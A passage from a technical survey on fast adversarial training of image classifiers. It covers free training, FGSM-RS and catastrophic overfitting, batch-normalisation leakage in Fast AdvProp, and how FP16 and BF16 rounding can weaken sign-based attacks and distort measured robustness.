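| ATTA-10 | 690 | 54.33% | 83.80% |

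As with YOPO, ATTA-1's 15-fold speedup over PGD-10 combines two effects. ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per batch as PGD-10 but trained 2.9 times faster, most likely because of ATTA's 40-epoch schedule. Cutting the steps from ten to one accounts for the remaining factor of 5.1.

Liu and colleagues had much the same idea. Their method takes one step of size ε/n₁ per epoch, continuing from the previous epoch's adversarial example, and starts over every n₂ epochs. They recommend making n₂ larger than n₁. With n₁ = 10 and n₂ = 20, a perturbation can reach its full size ε after ten epochs, and the network then trains on examples of that strength for the other ten. On CIFAR-10, they report up to 76% less training time than with iterative attacks and a drop of less than 3.78% in test accuracy.

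These methods store one perturbation per training image. At 32 bits per value, the perturbations take up about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10, which is manageable, but about 770 GB for ImageNet at the usual crop size, which is far more than a GPU can hold. The program would have to compress the ImageNet perturbations or fetch them from disk. Current methods also need extra memory. Pan and Yao measured peak memory use of 2.54 GB on CIFAR-10 for FGSM-PGI, a one-step method that builds its starting perturbation from earlier gradients, compared with 1.39 GB for a random start.

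### Batch normalisation and Fast AdvProp

Batch normalisation can also cause problems when gradients are reused. This common layer rescales its inputs using their mean and variance. At test time it uses running averages of these statistics from past batches, but during training it computes them from the current batch, so an image's output depends partly on the other images in that batch.

*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation needed for AdvProp, which adds adversarial examples to training to improve accuracy on ordinary and naturally corrupted images. AdvProp with a five-step attack takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images, uses a single step, and also uses the gradients from the attack pass to update the weights. It trains for 87 epochs instead of 105 to keep its total computation equal to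 that of ordinary training.

At first the training was unstable and the loss became undefined. Attacks normally run the network in test mode, where batch normalization uses running averages, while weight updates use the statistics of the current batch. Mei and colleagues suspected that mixing the two caused the instability and switched the attack to batch statistics.

As a result, the network classified 88.0% of the adversarial training images correctly but only 73.3% of the clean ones, although the adversarial images should be harder. The attack and the weight update used the same group of images, and Mei and colleagues concluded that information about the labels was leaking between images through the shared statistics. They fixed this by shuffling the adversarial images across GPUs before the second pass, so that each image was processed with a different group. Validation accuracy rose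 from 74.5% to 75.1%.

Mei and colleagues also corrected two imbalances. Attacked images go through the network twice, so they halved those images' weight in the loss. AdvProp keeps separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, and the adversarial layers were receiving only a fifth of the gradient, so they scaled it up to compensate. Without these two changes, a ResNet-50 scored 76.20% on ImageNet, no better than ordinary training. With both, it scored 76.53%.

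Free training also attacks and trains on the same batch m times, so a similar leak is possible. But such a leak cannot explain the method's robust accuracy, because the test attacks run on new images with the network in test mode.

### Short schedules and the position in 2026

Free training looked fast in 2019 because it was compared with runs of about 200 epochs. Wong and colleagues then shortened training for all the methods with a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily to a peak and falls back to zero. They looked for the smallest number of epochs that gave 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Free training no longer had an advantage, since PGD-7 needed 10 epochs and 17.49 minutes, and free training with m = 8 needed 80 epochs and 17.44 minutes.

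Free training and PGD-7 did the same amount of work in these runs. An epoch of free training here counts one pass per batch, so 80 epochs with eight repeats of each batch go through the data only ten times. PGD-7 also went through the data ten times, with eight passes per batch. A short schedule can reduce this number, but the network apparently has to train on each image at about ten separate points in training, and eight repeats in a row do not replace eight spread over training. Single-step training needed to go through the data 15 times, but with only two passes per batch, and took 6.34 minutes.

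Free training also required a lower learning rate. Wong and colleagues raised each method's peak learning rate as far as they could before the loss diverged, and reached 0.2 for PGD and single-step training but only 0.04 for free training. Eight updates in a row on the same images probably push the weights in similar directions, and momentum adds to the effect, so each update has to be smaller. This is a disadvantage in short schedules, which depend on large updates.

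In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, free training is faster than many of the more elaborate one-step methods and about as fast as the simplest. It took 1,979 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 1,941 for N-FGSM, a one-step method that starts from noise that can exceed the perturbation budget. Free training was less accurate, with 44.34% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3.4 points below N-FGSM, and 75.20% clean accuracy, against 78.59%. Starting from earlier gradients works better. FGSM-PGI, which does this, comes within a point of the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training with weight averaging, in 38% of the time.

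## Training against a one-step attack

Taking a single attack step saves more passes than any method of reusing gradients in a multi-step attack. The earliest adversarial training used a single step, but by 2018 most researchers had dropped this approach because the trained networks resisted only one-step attacks. Wong and colleagues revived it in 2020 by starting the step from a random point.

### Why researchers gave up one-step training

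In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet with one-step attacks on half the images in each batch. The network classified 77.6% of unmodified images correctly and 73.9% under a one-step attack with ε = 16/255. Under an attack of 20 small steps, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than an ordinary network's 0.7%.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" found that training with FGSM could raise accuracy on attacked images above accuracy on clean ones, an effect it called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the change is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise the label from it. Training with one fixed ε also gave robustness only to perturbations of that size, so the paper used a newly drawn ε for every image.

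*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) explained why training against a one-step attack is risky. The network's weights determine both the loss and the strength of the attack, so training can reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by making the loss surface curve so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer leads to damaging perturbations.

They found the second outcome in Kurakin and colleagues' network. A one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%, while a small random step followed by a gradient step, with the same total budget, gave 64.8%. Two gradient steps gave only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient first step.

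Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where networks trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD. They attributed the failure to the "very restricted set of adversarial examples" that FGSM produces. They added that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. They advised training against the strongest attack possible, and PGD training became the standard.

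*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already reported experiments in which a random start prevented label leaking and gradient masking in one-step training.

### FGSM-RS step by step

Wong and colleagues replaced the inherited starting perturbation of free adversarial training with random noise. Their method, usually called FGSM-RS, handles each batch as follows:

1. Draw every entry of δ at random, with equal probability anywhere between −ε and ε.
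2. Make one pass at x + δ to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every entry of δ by α = 1.25ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip every entry to the interval from −ε to ε.
5. Make a second pass at the new x + δ and update the weights.

FGSM-RS is PGD-1 with an unusually large step. It needs two passes per batch, one to compute the perturbation and one to update the weights. The passes cannot share a gradient computation as they do in free training, because the second is run on the perturbed input. Wong and colleagues therefore count one epoch of FGSM-RS as two ordinary epochs.

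### Which starts and step sizes work

Wong and colleagues varied the start and the step size on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained a PreActResNet-18 for 30 epochs, averaged three runs of each version and tested with PGD-50 and ten restarts:

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
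| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Every version took about 12 minutes to train, and a shorter schedule later cut this to about six. The two zeros come from a sudden collapse during training that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The collapse did not show up in clean accuracy, which was highest for the version with the largest step. In a finer search, robustness increased with step size up to 10/255, and steps larger than 11/255 led to collapse.

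A single pixel value shows how the versions differ. Suppose that the value is 100, that the budget is eight levels and that the gradient is positive wherever the attack starts. With a random start of −6 and a step of 10, the offset becomes +4 and the pixel value 104. With a start of +5, the step leads to +15, which the clipping reduces to +8, for a value of 108. The full set of possibilities is:

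| Start | Step in levels | Possible final offsets | Chance of exactly +8 | Root-mean-square offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | +8 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Previous perturbation | 8 | 0 or +8 | varies | varies |
| Random | 8 | 0 to +8 | 50% | 6.5 |
| Random | 10 | +2 to +8 | 62.5% | 7.1 |
| Random | 16 | +8 | 100% | 8.0 |

A negative gradient gives the same offsets with a minus sign. In both versions that collapsed, the pixel always ends at the edge of its budget. A step of 16 levels crosses the whole interval, so clipping removes the effect of the random start.

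Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to cover the entire budget. They hypothesized that a network trained only on offsets of −8 and +8 learns to resist only those, so an attacker can succeed with offsets in between. Consistent with this, when they ran PGD against a collapsed network, it produced more offsets between zero and the edge of the budget than it did against a robust network, where most lay near the edge.

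However, their own results do not fit the hypothesis well. A step of 10 never leaves a pixel within two levels of its original value, so it covers less of the budget than a step of 8, but it gave higher robustness. The inherited start is even harder to explain. If the first perturbation is zero, as in free training, full steps can produce only −8, 0 and +8 (apart from pixels close to black or white, where the valid range cuts a step short). That version still reached 42.37%.

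### Why the earlier random start failed

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017. Their attack, R+FGSM, divides the budget between a random step and a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is normally distributed noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

The attack experiments used α = ε/2. With a budget of eight levels, a pixel first moves four levels up or down at random, then four levels in the direction of the gradient's sign. The two moves either add up or cancel out, so the only possible offsets are −8, 0 and +8.

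R+FGSM was a strong attack but a poor training method. A network that Tramèr and colleagues trained with it on MNIST classified over 90% of images correctly under R+FGSM and only 18.0% under PGD-20. Wong and colleagues reran the method on MNIST at ε = 0.3, changing the start and the step size separately and using ten random seeds for each combination:

| Start | Step size | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
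|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or +0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| −0.15 or +0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The uniform start made the largest difference, and the larger step helped only in combination with it. A standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 35 implies that some R+FGSM runs ended up fairly robust while others had almost no robustness. A researcher who trained only one network could easily have concluded that the method worked reliably or that it didn't work at all, and both conclusions would have been wrong.

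### Exact verification on MNIST

Earlier one-step training had produced networks that only seemed robust, so a good score under PGD was not enough to convince sceptics. Wong and colleagues also used exact verification, which doesn't depend on an attack. This method represents the network as a mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for each unit that could be either on or off. A solver either finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the predicted label or proves that none exists.

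They trained the same small convolutional architecture on MNIST with FGSM-RS and with 40-step PGD, both at ε = 0.3:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Verified, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 89.90% | 96.7% |
| FGSM-RS | 99.20% | 97.53% | 88.77% | 96.8% |

The FGSM-RS network is robust at ε = 0.1. Its verified accuracy is 96.8%, which gradient masking cannot explain. This is less than a percentage point below its accuracy under PGD, so PGD missed few adversarial examples.

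The proof covers only a third of the budget used in training. At ε = 0.3 the program was too large to solve in a reasonable time, as it was for networks trained on larger datasets, so the evidence for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still comes from attacks. MNIST is also unusually easy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that converting its pixels to pure black or white gives similarly robust models without adversarial training.

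### Whether training needs a strong attack

Wong and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that defenders need strong attacks for testing but not for training. They supported this by comparing FGSM-RS, at 46.06%, with published results of 46.33% for free training and 45.80% for PGD-7. If they are right, a rough solution to the inner maximisation problem is enough for training, contrary to Mądry and colleagues' advice.

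Those older runs used different networks and weaker tests. When Wong and colleagues trained with PGD-7 themselves, using a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic as in their FGSM-RS runs, it reached 50.69%. That run lasted 40 epochs instead of 30, but the lead of more than four points over FGSM-RS also appears when the schedules match. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, trained with each method for 30 epochs at several budgets on CIFAR-10 and tested each network at its training budget, again with PGD-50 and ten restarts:

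| ε | Plain FGSM | FGSM-RS | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 78.64% | 79.47% |
| 4/255 | 67.11% | 66.12% | 68.29% |
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 58.85% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.08% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 45.02% |

The claim holds at 2/255, where the three methods are within a point of one another. PGD-10's advantage grows with the budget, and at 10/255 the random start no longer prevents the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found the same limit, with FGSM-RS working up to 9/255 but scoring 0% at 10/255.

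At the three smallest budgets, plain FGSM is slightly better than FGSM-RS. The random start weakens the training attack because part of the perturbation is noise, and where plain FGSM is stable, this only reduces robustness. On CIFAR-10, the random start helps by extending one-step training from about 6/255 to the usual budget of 8/255.

Even at moderate budgets, the method needs careful tuning. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) argues that it works only with specific step sizes and is sensitive to the network architecture. In the paper's experiments, the method often produced networks with masked gradients and no robustness to gradient-free attacks.

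Stability also depends on the starting weights. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports that plain FGSM is surprisingly stable when used to adapt a pretrained network to a new dataset. A one-step attack may therefore be adequate for fine-tuning at budgets where it would fail in training from scratch.

### Diversity or shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea that training perturbations must span the whole budget, including values between the extremes. They trained with PGD-10 but moved every entry of the finished perturbation to −ε or +ε. At ε = 8/255, for example, an offset of +3 levels became +8. Over five runs at this ε, the network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training. Plain FGSM, which also trains only on the extremes, scored 0.00%. Robust accuracy depended on choosing the right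 sign for each pixel, which the ten-step attack did much better than the one-step attack.

This leaves open whether variety helps a one-step attack in particular. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) measures how much two perturbations of the same image differ in direction. This diversity is zero for plain FGSM and positive for FGSM-RS. Among modified versions of FGSM-RS, those that later collapsed had almost the same diversity beforehand as those that did not. Once a network had collapsed, diversity rose to almost 1, the value for two perturbations at right angles, so high diversity cannot guarantee robustness.

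Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that random starts help by making perturbations shorter. For an image with d pixel values, they calculated the average squared length of an FGSM-RS perturbation as

d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

The expected squared length of the perturbation is dε² for plain FGSM, where d is the number of input dimensions and ε is the largest change allowed in each. For FGSM-RS, it is 0.67dε² with a step of ε and 0.79dε² with the recommended step of 1.25ε. It returns to dε² with a step of 2ε, the step size at which FGSM-RS collapsed. FGSM uses a straight-line approximation to the loss. The error of this approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so the attack is more accurate when the perturbation is shorter.

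If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well as a random start. At ε = 8/255, the recommended version of FGSM-RS has about the same average length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with both and stopped each run before any collapse. The smaller step gave 45.35%, FGSM-RS gave 45.60%, and a full FGSM step gave 36.35%. Because plain FGSM involves no randomness, this result is also evidence against diversity as the explanation.

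The length explanation fits the MNIST runs with R+FGSM poorly. R+FGSM perturbations have an average squared length of only 0.50dε², because about half the entries return to zero. The uniform start with a full step produces the longest perturbations of the four combinations, at 0.67dε², and it was by far the most robust and consistent.

The N-FGSM experiments of de Jorge and colleagues are stronger evidence against the length account. N-FGSM draws its random start from −2ε to 2ε, takes a step of ε and does not clip the result to the budget. In the pixel example, the final offset can be anywhere from −8 to +24. Its average squared length is 2.33dε², nearly three times that of FGSM-RS. If the length account were right, N-FGSM should collapse sooner than plain FGSM, but it reached 48.12% at 8/255 and still worked at 16/255.

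They also varied the noise while holding the step at 10/255 and leaving out the clipping. Robust accuracy was 0.00% with noise of up to half of ε, 49.68% with noise of up to ε, and 49.77% with noise of up to 2ε. More noise makes the perturbation longer, so here training worked only with the longer perturbations. Normally distributed noise with the same spread gave almost identical results.

De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack. The loss surface around the test image they plotted was still nearly linear after N-FGSM training but badly distorted after FGSM and FGSM-RS training. They suggest that strong noise smooths the loss during training and so keeps the one-step attack effective. They also explain that clipping does harm because, after a large random start, it can remove much of the gradient step and leave mostly noise.

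A shorter perturbation can therefore stabilise one-step training at moderate budgets, but so can more diverse perturbation sizes. *SORA* reports that in a collapsed network trained at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply for perturbations of 2/255 but remained high at 6/255. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with a fixed ε. The SORA method uses a similar remedy to theirs, drawing a separate random step size for every pixel value.

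The most recent account attributes catastrophic overfitting less to the attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, argues that the weights drift in directions that destroy robustness but barely change the training loss. His one-step method randomly moves each pixel up or down by half of ε, as R+FGSM does, then takes a full step and clips the result. When ε is eight levels, the only possible offsets are −8, −4, +4 and +8.

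With extra loss terms and a rule that resets the weights when robustness drops, it reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Without the resets, half the runs collapsed. Wong and colleagues' MNIST runs used the same start and step size without the extra terms or the resets, and averaged 26.53%. The choice of start is therefore probably only part of what keeps one-step training stable.

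## Half-precision arithmetic

FGSM-RS needs only two passes per batch, and half-precision arithmetic makes each pass faster by storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of the usual 32. Wong and colleagues used half precision for all their fast CIFAR-10 models. The technique comes from ordinary training, where it rarely affects accuracy. In adversarial training, however, the attack uses the sign of the gradient for every pixel, and a small gradient value can lose its sign by rounding to zero in 16 bits.

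### Three number formats

A computer stores a fractional number much as scientific notation does, with a sign, a fraction and an exponent. The exponent bits set how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits set how close together neighbouring numbers lie. FP32, or single precision, is the default in most training programs. FP16 (half precision) and BF16 (bfloat16) both take up 16 bits but divide them differently, as Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, set out:

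| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Fraction bits | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| Largest value | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Smallest value at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Next number after 1 | 1.00000012 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |

The gap between neighbouring FP16 numbers doubles at each power of two. It is about 0.001 just above 1 and grows to 1 just above 1,024, so 1,024.1 rounds to 1,024.

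Below 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, FP16 numbers are 2⁻²⁴ (about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸) apart, so anything smaller than half that spacing, about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, rounds to zero. BF16 can represent numbers about as small as FP32 can, so gradients rarely round to zero in it, but it keeps only two or three significant digits.

### Why 16-bit numbers save time

Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, list three possible limits on a program's speed: how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it moves numbers to and from memory, and latency, the fixed delay in starting each operation. Sixteen-bit numbers help with the first two.

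The arithmetic gains come mostly from tensor cores, circuits that NVIDIA introduced with its Volta GPUs in 2017. They multiply small FP16 matrices and can add up the products in FP32. On the GPUs of that time, half-precision arithmetic ran two to eight times as fast as single precision. Convolutions benefit most because they consist almost entirely of matrix multiplications. Batch normalisation and activation functions do little arithmetic per number, so they are limited by memory traffic and gain from moving half as many bytes.

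Training in half precision also needs roughly half the memory, since stored layer outputs take up most of the memory used. The saving allows larger batches, which use more of a GPU's capacity. This hardly matters for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which needs little memory, but it matters more for ImageNet.

### The mixed-precision recipe

Running everything in FP16 damages some networks. Narang and colleagues therefore combine the two formats, an approach called mixed precision. One training step goes as follows:

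1. Keep the weights in FP32 (the master weights) and round a copy of them to FP16.
2. Run the forward pass with the FP16 copy and store the layer outputs in FP16.
3. Multiply the loss by a constant S, the loss scale.
4. Run the backward pass in FP16. By the chain rule, every gradient comes out S times as large.
5. Convert the weight gradients to FP32 and divide them by S.
6. Update the master weights.

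Without master weights, small updates are lost to rounding. Suppose a weight equals 1 and each training step should add 0.0004. The next FP16 number above 1 is 1.00098, so the sum rounds back to 1, and the weight is still 1 after a hundred steps. In FP32 it would have reached 1.04. In a Mandarin speech-recognition model, updating FP16 weights directly reduced accuracy by 80% in relative terms, while using master weights matched the results of FP32 training.

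Loss scaling protects small gradients during the backward pass. One object detector failed to train in FP16 without it, but a scale of 8 was enough to match FP32. Other networks needed more, and Narang and colleagues used values from 8 to about 32,000. If the scale S is too large, gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite. Most programs now adjust S automatically, lowering it as soon as an overflow occurs and raising it after a run of steps without one. NVIDIA's *Taking Advantage of Mixed Precision to Accelerate Training Using PyTorch* recommends discarding any batch whose gradients overflow. Each discarded batch wastes eight passes in PGD-7 training, compared with one in standard training.

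Long sums also need 32 bits. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a running sum of ones never passes 2,048. Batch normalisation on 128 feature maps of 32 by 32 values adds 131,072 numbers for each channel. The layer can still read and write FP16 numbers if it adds in FP32, which takes no extra time because memory traffic limits the layer's speed.

With this recipe, six standard ImageNet classifiers came within 0.3 percentage points of their FP32 accuracy or slightly exceeded it. None needed loss scaling.

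### When an attack gradient rounds to zero

In ordinary training, a gradient that rounds to zero usually does little harm, because a weight with such a small gradient would hardly have moved. In a sign-based attack, a pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step, however small the gradient is. If rounding turns that gradient into zero, the pixel value does not move, because the sign of zero is zero.

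Averaging the loss makes this more likely. PyTorch and TensorFlow by default divide the summed cross-entropy loss by the number of images in the batch. Each image's gradient depends almost entirely on its own loss, so in a batch of 128 it comes out 128 times smaller than if the image were alone. Take a pixel value whose gradient would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a single image:

| Loss used in the attack | Exact gradient | Stored in FP16 | Sign |
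|---|---|---|---|
| One image, or the sum over 128 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | + |
| Mean over 128 images | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, with a loss scale of 1,024 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | + |

With the mean loss and no scaling, plain FGSM leaves this value unchanged. FGSM-RS leaves it at its random starting point, so a value of 100 with a random offset of −6 levels stays at 94 when it should have moved to 104. Converting the gradient to FP32 afterwards doesn't help, because the sign has already been lost.

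In exact arithmetic, multiplying the loss by a positive number does not change the signs of the gradient, so an attack that uses only those signs gives the same result whether the program sums the loss or averages it. In FP16 the choice matters, and summing over 128 images has the same effect as averaging with a loss scale of 128. The attack never has to divide the scale out, but free adversarial training does, because its weight update uses gradients from the same backward pass.

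The image gradient may also need a larger loss scale than the weight gradients do. Zhao, Vogel and Ahmed (2019), in *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training*, measured gradients throughout an object detector and found that layers closer to the input needed a higher scale. A scale that suits those layers can cause overflow or severe rounding errors near the output, so they compute a separate scale for each layer from the statistics of its weights and gradients. They developed this method for ordinary training, but the same problem would arise in an attack because the image gradient passes through every layer.

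### Experiments on averaged and summed losses

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much averaging the loss weakens an attack. They attacked four ordinary, pretrained ImageNet classifiers with a one-step attack and with 32-step PGD, using 10,000 test images in batches of 1 to 128. They ran each attack with both the mean and the summed loss, and in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

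Larger batches weakened the attacks on every network when the loss was averaged over the batch, but not when it was summed. The largest drop was on InceptionV3 under PGD in 32-bit arithmetic, where the success rate fell from 94.54% for single images to 85.47% for batches of 128. Sixteen-bit attacks were weaker than 32-bit attacks throughout, but in large batches, 16-bit attacks with the summed loss often did better than 32-bit attacks with the mean loss.

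The drop on InceptionV3 came from an attack that limits the perturbation's total (ℓ2) length. The drop was much smaller under the ℓ∞ limit, the usual choice in adversarial training. Redgrave and Crum attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, but dividing by 128 rarely rounds an FP32 number to zero, so this explanation is doubtful for a 32-bit result. An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length, and attack programs often set a small minimum for that length to avoid dividing by zero. If the averaged gradient is shorter than the minimum, the step is too short. This could explain why the drop was largest for ℓ2 attacks, though the experiments did not test it.

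None of the four networks was adversarially trained. Redgrave and Crum warn that weakened attacks during training could lower a model's true robustness, and they consider summing the loss awkward in training because it would require retuning the learning rate and momentum. PGD training and FGSM-RS can avoid this retuning because they compute the attack and the weight update in separate passes, so the program can sum the loss in the attack passes and average it in the update.

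### Spacing and pixel values

BF16 avoids most rounding to zero, but its wide spacing limits how precisely it can represent a perturbed pixel. Between 0.5 and 1, the range that holds the brighter half of pixel values, neighbouring numbers are 1/2,048 apart in FP16 and 1/256 apart in BF16. In this range, a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 covers about 64 steps in FP16 and 8 in BF16, which is about as coarse as the 8-bit image file itself.

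Suppose a pixel value is 200/255, or 0.7843, and the attack adds 0.001. In FP16 the stored value rises by two steps, from 1,606/2,048 to 1,608/2,048. In BF16 both the old and the new value round to 201/256, so the change disappears. The perturbation is lost only when the program adds it to the pixel. BF16 can store it on its own because representable numbers are closer together near zero.

Rounding can also push a perturbed pixel outside the budget ε. The error is at most half the gap between adjacent representable values, which for bright pixels is about 6% of ε in BF16 and 0.8% in FP16. The perturbation in a test that stores its images in BF16 may therefore be slightly larger or smaller than the reported one. The program should keep the clean image and the perturbation in FP32 and compute the attack steps and clipping in that format.

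The first layer still rounds its input to 16 bits, so the network never trains on the exact perturbed image. Many programs first subtract the dataset's average pixel value, which brings the numbers closer to zero, where 16-bit values are somewhat more closely spaced. Without this subtraction, the random start of FGSM-RS in BF16 gives a bright pixel only about 17 possible offsets. This coarseness is probably harmless, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion lost no robustness when they moved every entry of a PGD-10 perturbation to −ε or +ε, which leaves only two possible offsets.

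In adversarial training, a sensible division between the formats is therefore:

| Quantity | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of convolutions | 16 bits | They account for most of the arithmetic and memory |
| Master weights and momentum | 32 bits | Small updates have to add up |
| Sums in batch normalisation, softmax and the loss | 32 bits | Long sums lose small terms |
| Clean image and perturbation | 32 bits | Steps and clipping have to be exact |

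The last row adds almost nothing to memory use.

### The settings behind the published timings

Wong and colleagues used Apex, an NVIDIA library that applies the recipe to an existing PyTorch program with a few lines of code. Its level O1 leaves the network in FP32 and intercepts PyTorch functions so that convolutions run in FP16 and precision-sensitive operations run in FP32. Level O2 converts the network itself to FP16, but according to NVIDIA's documentation, it keeps batch normalisation in FP32 and uses master weights and automatic loss scaling by default. Level O3 puts everything in FP16 and is mainly for showing how fast a model could run.

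The ImageNet experiments used O1. The CIFAR-10 experiments used O2 with loss scaling turned off, because training showed no problems without it and was slightly faster. Only the original size of the CIFAR-10 attack gradients therefore kept them from rounding to zero. The trained networks were robust, so most of the gradients must have kept their signs, but the attack could easily have left a small share of pixels unchanged without anyone noticing.

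PyTorch now has its own mixed-precision tool, `torch.cuda.amp`, and its developers recommend it over Apex.

### Measured savings

The clearest timings come from ImageNet, where Wong and colleagues ran the same training in both precisions on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. FGSM-RS went through three phases with progressively larger images:

| Training | Single precision | Mixed precision | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
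| FGSM-RS, phase 1 (min/epoch) | 22.65 | 20.07 | 11% |
| FGSM-RS, phase 2 (min/epoch) | 65.97 | 53.39 | 19% |
| FGSM-RS, phase 3 (min/epoch) | 114.45 | 95.93 | 16% |
| FGSM-RS, whole run (hours) | 14.59 | 12.14 | 17% |
| Free, m = 4, whole run (hours) | 52.20 | 38.76 | 26% |

The abstract of "Fast Is Better than Free" compares 12 hours of training for FGSM-RS with about 50 for free training, a ratio of 4.3 when calculated from the unrounded times. But only the FGSM-RS run used mixed precision. When both methods use it, the ratio is 3.2.

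Even the 26% saving is well below the 50% that would result if halving the number of bits doubled the speed. Narang and colleagues measured speedups of two to six times, but only for operations limited by arithmetic or memory traffic. Much of a training run consists of other work, such as reading and cropping images or launching GPU programs. If mixed precision doubled the speed of one part of the work and didn't change the rest, that part would make up about a third of the FGSM-RS run and half of the free run.

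The difference between the two methods may come from how often they load data. Free training with m = 4 makes four passes over each batch it reads, while FGSM-RS makes two. Reading images, which mixed precision does not speed up, therefore probably takes a larger share of the FGSM-RS run. The two runs also used different programs, which could account for some of the difference.

No comparable timings seem to exist for CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues ran all their CIFAR-10 experiments in mixed precision. Their PGD-7 epochs were about 14 times faster than those of the older TensorFlow program, but that program also trained a much larger network, so the ratio does not measure the effect of mixed precision. The 17% to 26% saved on ImageNet is the best available guide, but it may not carry over to much smaller images.

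### Precision and measured robustness

Testing in half precision can make a network look more robust than it is. For this reason, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in half precision but always tested in single precision. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, reports that attacks were significantly stronger in 32-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, and its experiments use 32 bits throughout.

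Confident predictions, which Croce and Hein had already found to stall PGD, make the problem worse. Let z₁ be the network's raw score for the correct label, z₂ the next highest score and p the probability it gives to the correct label. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show that the main term of the cross-entropy gradient is

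(1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)

If only one other label is plausible, 1 − p is approximately e^−(z₁ − z₂). For a gap of 13 between the two scores, this is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. Averaging over 128 images reduces it to 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, which FP16 rounds to zero. The whole image then has no gradient, so the attack stops. A loss scale of 1,024 would prevent this, but only until the gap reaches about 19.

Yu and colleagues change the scores instead of the loss. Their earlier method divided all the scores by the current gap, so that the new gap is always 1. With two plausible labels, 1 − p is then about 0.27. Their 2025 version analyzes rounding errors to derive the best target for the gap. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it gave stronger attacks than cross-entropy and three other losses. The rounding term in their error bound is 8,192 times larger for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones.

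An attack may also work in one precision and fail in another. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) tested this on speech recognition, using audio that attackers had altered to make a 32-bit model output a chosen sentence. The attack always worked in FP32, but it failed in 28% of cases when the same model ran in FP16 and in 83% when it ran in BF16. Such attacks often change the audio only as much as necessary, so a little rounding can undo them. Image attacks that use the whole perturbation budget may be less fragile, but a tester should still compute the attack in the precision in which the network runs, or check both.

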